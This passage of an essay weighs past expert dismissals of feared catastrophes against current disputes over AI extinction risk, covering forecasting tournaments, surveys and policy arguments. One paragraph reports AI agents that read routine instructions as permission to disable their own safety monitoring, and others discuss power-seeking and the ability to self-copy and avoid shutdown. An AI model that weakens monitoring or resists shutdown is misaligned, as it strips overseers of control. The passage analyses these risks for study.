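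In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. He was right about the method he had tried, which was bombarding atoms with charged particles. But those experiments were no evidence about untried methods, just as years of seeing liquid water in Sumatra were no evidence about whether water freezes in a Muscovy winter. One such method was a chain reaction driven by neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before.

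### Halley's comet and polywater

Early in 1910 astronomers found traces of cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in Halley's comet. The Earth was due to pass through or near the comet's tail in May, and newspapers reported that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion thought the gas might end all life on the planet. Some people sealed their windows, and others bought "comet pills".

Most astronomers dismissed the danger because a comet's tail is extremely thin. A rough modern calculation supports them. It assumes that the tail held 1,000 molecules per cubic centimetre, which is far too many, that all of them were cyanogen, and that the Earth swept up ten million kilometres of it. Even if every molecule reached the air people breathed, the gas would make up only about 50 parts in a trillion. Gases of this kind kill at around 100 parts in a million, about two million times that concentration. The Earth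 had also probably passed through another comet's tail in 1861, with no ill effects. The astronomers' reasoning was already sound before May 1910, and the uneventful night added little support to it.

The second scare was about a new form of water, thick and slow to freeze, that Soviet chemists reported in the 1960s. They said it formed in very narrow quartz tubes, and American researchers named it polywater. In 1969 the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a little of it might turn the oceans into polywater. He urged laboratories to handle it like a deadly virus until someone had shown it was safe.

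Other scientists, including the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, rejected the warning. The best argument against it was that water and quartz have been in contact all over the Earth for billions of years. If polywater could form that way and then spread, the oceans would have turned into it long ago. Like the argument from cosmic rays, this works only if nature had already made whatever the laboratories were making.

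In this case it didn't matter, because there was no polywater. By the early 1970s chemists had shown that the samples were ordinary water with impurities. One of them, Denis Rousseau, found that his own sweat gave much the same results. Those who dismissed the danger were right, though many of them had been wrong about the substance. Donahoe's request for care was reasonable while so many chemists believed polywater was real.

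### Comparing the cases

The table adds the two dismissals from physics, the burning atmosphere and the Large Hadron Collider.

| Case | Source of the figure or claim | Margin | Independent checks | Assessors' incentives | Within tested conditions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo's yield | Model of a new fuel | Upper limit about twice the best estimate | Few, because of secrecy | Wanted the test to go ahead | No | Estimate failed, upper limit held |
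| Shuttle, 1 in 100,000 | Managers' belief | None | Engineers and rocket records disagreed | Launch schedule | No, colder than earlier launches | Failed |
| Reactors, 1 in 20,000 | List of possible accidents | None, as it was a best estimate | A review criticised its stated uncertainty | Government wanted to reassure the public | Partly | Too low by 4 to 10 times |
| Fukushima tsunami | Past tsunamis and assumed faults | Site 4 metres above the estimate | A 2008 calculation gave 15.7 metres | Cost of new defences | No | Failed |
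| 25-sigma losses | Bell curve | Vast on paper | Earlier crashes contradicted it | Profits, then excuses | No | Failed |
| Kelvin's age of the Earth | Physics of cooling | Twofold range | Perry and geologists disagreed | Reputation | No, nobody could observe the interior | Failed |
| Rutherford's "moonshine" | Experiments with particle beams | Large for that method | None for other methods | Little at stake | Only for that method | Failed |
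| Halley's comet | Thinness of the tail | About 2 million | The 1861 comet | Little at stake | Probably, in 1861 | Held up |
| Polywater | Long contact of water and quartz | Not calculated | Many laboratories | Some wanted to continue the research | Yes, if nature had made it | Held up |
| Burning atmosphere | Energy gained and lost | About 100 million in energy | Later measurements | War | No | Held up |
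| Large Hadron Collider | Theory and the survival of stars | Large, but differs by argument | Mostly other physicists in the field | Wanted to run the machine | Partly, through cosmic rays | No disaster, and theory supports it |

Incentives don't distinguish the dismissals that failed from those that held up. The physicists at Los Alamos and CERN wanted to go ahead as badly as NASA's managers did, but the physicists were right. Rutherford's dismissal failed even though he had little to gain from it. A strong incentive is a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

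Margins of error are a better guide, provided they are in a physical quantity. The astronomers of 1910 could have been wrong about the comet's gas by a factor of a thousand without putting anybody in danger. The bell curve gave banks a seemingly much larger margin, but in probability. That margin came from extending the curve far beyond the data, and it disappeared when somebody chose a different curve.

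Disagreement was also a warning in most of the failures. People with relevant knowledge had already objected or come up with a very different figure, and those in charge had reasons for setting it aside. Experts disagreed about the comet and polywater too, but the critics of those dismissals had no measurement or calculation that pointed to danger, whereas Boisjoly had evidence of damaged seals and the engineers in Tokyo had calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

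Most of the failures also involved conditions that nobody had tested, such as a new fuel or a colder launch. Benjamin and colleagues found the same pattern in rockets. The early risk from all causes was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which its designers had developed in a hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which engineers had built from an older rocket by replacing the parts that had failed, the two were nearly equal. The main exception is the dismissal of atmospheric ignition, which held up even though nobody in 1945 had come close to testing the conditions of the Trinity explosion, so it depended entirely on the margin.

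### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

The list can't show that experts who dismiss a danger are usually wrong, because people remember dismissals that failed and forget nearly all the ones that held up. Suppose experts have dismissed 10,000 dangers and been wrong about 20. If people remember all 20 failures but only one success in a thousand, a historian will find 20 failures and about ten successes. Experts will seem to be wrong two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is one in 500.

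The correct dismissals on the list are unusual too. People remember Halley's comet because of the comet pills, and polywater because so many chemists were fooled. Nobody records the times an engineer correctly decided that a worrying reading was harmless.

Selection can also make past dismissals look more reliable than they were. If a dismissed catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the failure. Other dismissals may be wrong but appear to have held up because the dangerous conditions haven't occurred yet. In 2010, the tsunami estimate for Fukushima would have counted as having held up for more than forty years.

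Calculating an error rate requires a complete record. Two examples are the count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, which includes the flights that went well, and the comparison of the Rasmussen figure with all the years that reactors have run. Records like these suggest that careful analysts of complicated new machines tend to underestimate the risk by a factor of roughly three to ten. But those factors come from risks of about one in ten to one in 20,000, where enough accidents happened to check the estimates. Nobody has a comparable record for dangers that experts put at one in a billion, so there is no good reason to think that multiplying such a figure by ten would be enough.

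## A current dispute: whether AI could cause human extinction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

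Ball (2026) reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told Cooper, the television presenter who had interviewed Coxon, that he could stop worrying about that scenario.

With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction is 800 million expected deaths. If Hubinger is even roughly right, the difference between one in a million and one in a billion doesn't matter here. If the risk is near zero, there should be grounds for saying so, such as a long track record, a physical limit or a reason the scenario cannot work.

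### Near zero, low for now, and no number

People who reject Hubinger's figure may mean that the probability is near zero, that it is low for the next few years, or that nobody can justify any number. Each claim needs a different defence.

The full title of Marcus's post ends with "by 2030". He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", and he presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Someone could agree with all of that and still put the risk by 2100 at 5%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, and that his 10% is for a future without proper safeguards. Marcus and Hubinger may therefore disagree very little about today's systems.

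Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no number is justified and calls such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". She describes Hubinger's 10% as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, but his post gave that figure for a decade. If the current risk is low and grows with the technology, most of his 10% would fall after 2030.

Her argument also can't show that the risk is negligible, because if there is no basis for saying 10%, there is also none for saying one in a billion. Ball avoids this problem by saying that he objects to the framing, in which the industry sets the terms of the debate, rather than to the probabilities.

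### Looking for a route to extinction

The strongest grounds for dismissing earlier feared catastrophes are missing for AI. Physicists could calculate that conditions fell short of those needed to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of 100 million, but nobody has made a comparable calculation for AI. There is also no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival under cosmic rays. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that counting the people AI has killed so far would give a very low probability of extinction, but only for current technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

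Marcus gives a different reason. He argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill everybody, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it could. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but finds it weak on this point. He adds that people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about war.

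Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the danger seriously but point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon found that it would be immensely difficult for an AI to cause human extinction, but they could not rule it out.

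It is also unclear who the experts on this question are. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that in most scenarios the direct cause of death is something else, such as a virus or nuclear weapons. Whether those could kill everyone is a question for experts in other sciences. Hubinger's job gives him unusual knowledge of how AI systems behave and how fast they are improving, but hardly any knowledge of whether scattered groups of people would survive.

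The usual reply to Marcus is that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to say how. This is a fair answer to a demand for the exact steps an AI would take, but a less convincing reason to expect extinction. A chess player starts with the same pieces as the opponent and knows every rule. An AI would start with whatever access people had given it, and would have to learn much of what it needed by trying things in the physical world.

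A second reply concerns the evidence, and in that respect it seems better to me than the first. A failed search for a route to extinction is informative only to the extent that the searchers would have found a route if one existed. Responsible authors also leave out the details. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, deliberately avoid describing methods of causing mass harm. The lack of a convincing published plan is therefore weaker evidence that no route exists than it would be for a harmless subject.

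### Motives, steps and precedents

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says his main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks his objections at the time had long been answered by people who have studied the subject. One common answer is that a system could be dangerous without hostility, because more resources and freedom from interruption would help it with almost any task. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a possibility but deny that every capable AI must seek power.

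Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity, and that if it didn't, people could call on other, friendly AIs. The first claim is a hope that intelligence brings such values with it, and there is no record of superintelligent systems to check it against. Friendly AIs would be a real safeguard if they failed for different reasons from the hostile one, but systems that share training methods might fail together.

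The number of steps to extinction is another reason for a low figure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one sequence of six transitions, from a hazardous AI process to real-world effects, wide spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and finally extinction or some other permanent loss. They assign no probabilities, but at 10% each the product would be one in a million. However, the steps may have a common cause, as with the laboratory's safeguards. If there were a 1% chance of an AI so capable that each step became 80% likely, that case alone would add about 0.26% to the total probability.

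Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of extinction risk. In a study in which people worried about AI debated sceptics, the worried group began the summary of its position by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival needed six safeguards and each had a 90% chance of working, humanity's chance of surviving would be 53%. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions. They differ on whether one failure is enough for disaster or one success is enough for safety, and breaking the scenario into smaller steps doesn't settle that.

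Precedents are no easier to agree on. Shendruk notes that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. The sceptics in that debate started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the arrival of humans, which drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. That analogy is imperfect because people design AI and decide when to deploy it, while the mammals had no such control over humans. The reference class problem arises again here, because no class is close enough to settle the argument.

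These arguments make a good case that extinction is much less likely than a severe disaster involving AI, but they don't show that its probability is as low as one in a million. If there is a one-in-100 chance that the whole case is mistaken, the chance of extinction in that event would have to be below one in 10,000. Nothing above supports such confidence.

### The forecasting tournament

Forecasters argued at length about whether AI could cause human extinction before the public did. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included "superforecasters", who have proven records of accurate forecasting, and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The organisers could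 not wait until 2100 to check forecasts, so for distant questions the rewards depended partly on predicting other participants' forecasts.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. According to Shendruk, individual answers ranged from zero to about 75% in nearly every group, and specialists in general existential risk had the highest median, 4.75%.

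Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were updating by Bayes' theorem, but less so if participants were seeking confirmation of their views on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

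The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed. It asked 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe, which includes some outcomes short of extinction, moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts, so that group isn't a representative sample of expert opinion.

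| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 2036 | above 10% | over 100,000 times |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | about 3% | 30,000 times |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3,800 times |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 200,000 times |
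| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 1,200 times |

None of these probabilities is near zero by the standard of one in a million. The sceptics who had spent the most time on the question, a median of 80 hours each, ended at about one in 830, and many of them considered their own figures worryingly high. The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but if their risk were spread evenly up to 2100, it would be about 0.05% a decade, and his figure would be about 200 times as high.

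In 2023, both the sceptics and the worried group put the chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 at about 90%. Their median forecasts imply that, given such AI, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly one in 750 for the sceptics and nearly one in four for the worried group. They disagreed about how long it would take to get from such AI to vastly superhuman AI, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

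Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were nearly the same. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This category is broader than extinction, so the 30% isn't the sceptics' estimate of the chance that everyone dies. But the similar forecasts mean that much of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about when it would cause harm.

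### What the forecasters have got right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| Result in AI | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
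| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this assumes the results are independent. They may not be, because language models improving faster than people expected could explain all four. The true combined ratio is probably much closer to 3.7.

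The results suggest that the superforecasters expected AI to develop more slowly than it has, and anyone whose low estimate for extinction depends on slow progress should raise it. But the results do not establish that the superforecasters' 0.38% is also too low. The sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by 2100, and their figures were low because of what they thought would happen afterwards. A gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of whether an AI would try to kill people or could succeed.

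Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions are a poor test of small probabilities, for the same reason that a safe run of a collider is. The Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so the accuracy results don't show whose extinction estimate to trust.

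More questions will be resolved in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence existed, and the experts gave 9%. But the 2023 group expected such results to do little to narrow their disagreement. One of the best questions they could find was whether independent testers would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

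The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory would, and some have since appeared. In October 2026 ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, on two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. If such incidents were ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, a sceptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% should raise it to about 1.2%, and someone who put it at 20% should raise it to about 71%. The true ratio may be much smaller, because clumsy but harmless systems could also make this mistake. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), still rejected the predictions of extinction after the year's incidents with rogue agents.

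### How the question changes the answer

People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, described a test with college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% when they answered with a percentage. It was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they first saw the odds of some rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

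The gap between those two answers is far larger than the gap between Hubinger and the superforecasters, but it doesn't show that the lower answer is right. Someone thinking in percentages may never consider anything below 1%, while a list of rare accidents may suggest that the answer should be low too. The college graduates were not practised forecasters, who are probably harder to sway. But a near-zero figure from a survey is poor evidence of a near-zero risk if a different layout would have produced 5%.

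Specialists' answers also vary with the wording, though by much less. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. This is the conjunction fallacy again, because the second event is one way for the first to happen. Shendruk quotes the survey's warning that there are signs "these experts are not accurate forecasters" on the questions it asked.

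Franzen cites a September 2026 public poll of about 2,300 respondents, 64% of whom thought advanced AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival eventually. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and a threat to survival isn't the same as extinction, so the result can't be turned into a probability to compare with Hubinger's.

### Whether policy should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, considers the ways someone might arrive at a probability. Human extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, such as the past accidents an insurer can count. There is also no theory of how AI and society will develop that is comparable to the physics astronomers use to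 work out the risk of an asteroid. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that forecasters have no special knowledge to make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

Most of this is right. The tournament supports it, since the organisers could infer nothing useful about participants' long-run estimates from their short-run accuracy. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people can't yet list the harmful events advanced AI could cause, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody knows what to assign them to.

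People may still need probability estimates even when those estimates are unreliable. A government that spends more on AI risk than on alien invasion, to use Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison, has judged AI risk to be more probable or easier to reduce. Huw Price similarly argues that whenever doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. If the risk from AI is too uncertain to estimate, it is also hard to be confident that restricting AI would increase it.

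A product manager at the forecasting company Metaculus replied to the essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities let people keep track of who has been right about AI, and that they can complement methods such as scenario planning. For example, if the superforecasters had only called a gold medal at the olympiad "unlikely", nobody could have said how wrong they were. This benefit is much smaller for extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast, so numbers are more useful for the earlier steps.

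To improve the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not occurred, and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost. The American government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. Writing more scenarios would identify some dangers nobody has thought of, and might reassure people if a frightening scenario turned out to need many unlikely details. Keeping the two jobs separate is sensible, because people who write a vivid story tend to find it too plausible. The underwriters would still have no past extinctions to learn from, so the method looks more promising for large but survivable disasters.

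In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their wider view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but their first tests suggest that it can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected papers produced by leading AI agents. They want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

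This argument supports the view that change will be slow, but not a near-zero probability of extinction. It is strongest for AI that has effects only once people adopt it, much as a drug reaches patients only after hospitals approve it. It is weaker for a system that takes unapproved actions, because slow institutions can delay those actions only if they control what the system can reach. Resilience is useful at almost any probability of extinction. For example, better defences against pandemics would save lives whether the next dangerous virus came from an AI, a laboratory or a bat.

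### "Big bang, low bar"

Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. His title sums up the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He saw no reason to choose between present and future risks, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

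Price used the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even that limit looks too high, because a serious accident kills at most a few hundred people. A one-in-10-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, far more than the ten or so that Kent thought most people would accept from a collider. Price also didn't specify a period, and a limit of one in ten million a year would allow about a hundred times as much risk as the same limit per century.

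He answers the worry about Pascal's mugging by saying that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. A critic could object that a mugger can name any probability he likes, but the argument doesn't depend on the people who are most worried. Even the sceptics, who were free to choose a lower number, gave 0.12%, which is 12,000 times Price's limit.

The principle helps people decide when to take a risk seriously, but not how large the risk is or which precautions would reduce it. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. For someone who puts the risk at 0.12%, that reduction would remove five-sixths of it. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number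 of lives saved is about 800,000 for someone who puts the risk at 10% and about 10,000 for someone who puts it at 0.12%. Either number would justify a small research institute, but the two might justify very different limits on AI development.

Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on people who want to set the concern aside, because wrongly ignoring the danger would do far more harm than wrongly studying it. This seems fair for deciding whether to investigate. For decisions with larger consequences, both sides have something to prove, as they did with Brookhaven's collider. People who demand a worldwide halt to AI development have to show that the danger is large enough to justify one, and a company that builds superintelligence has to show that the danger is small enough to proceed. Hubinger admits that Anthropic, his own company, has no plan yet for aligning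 such a system, which suggests that it could not show this.
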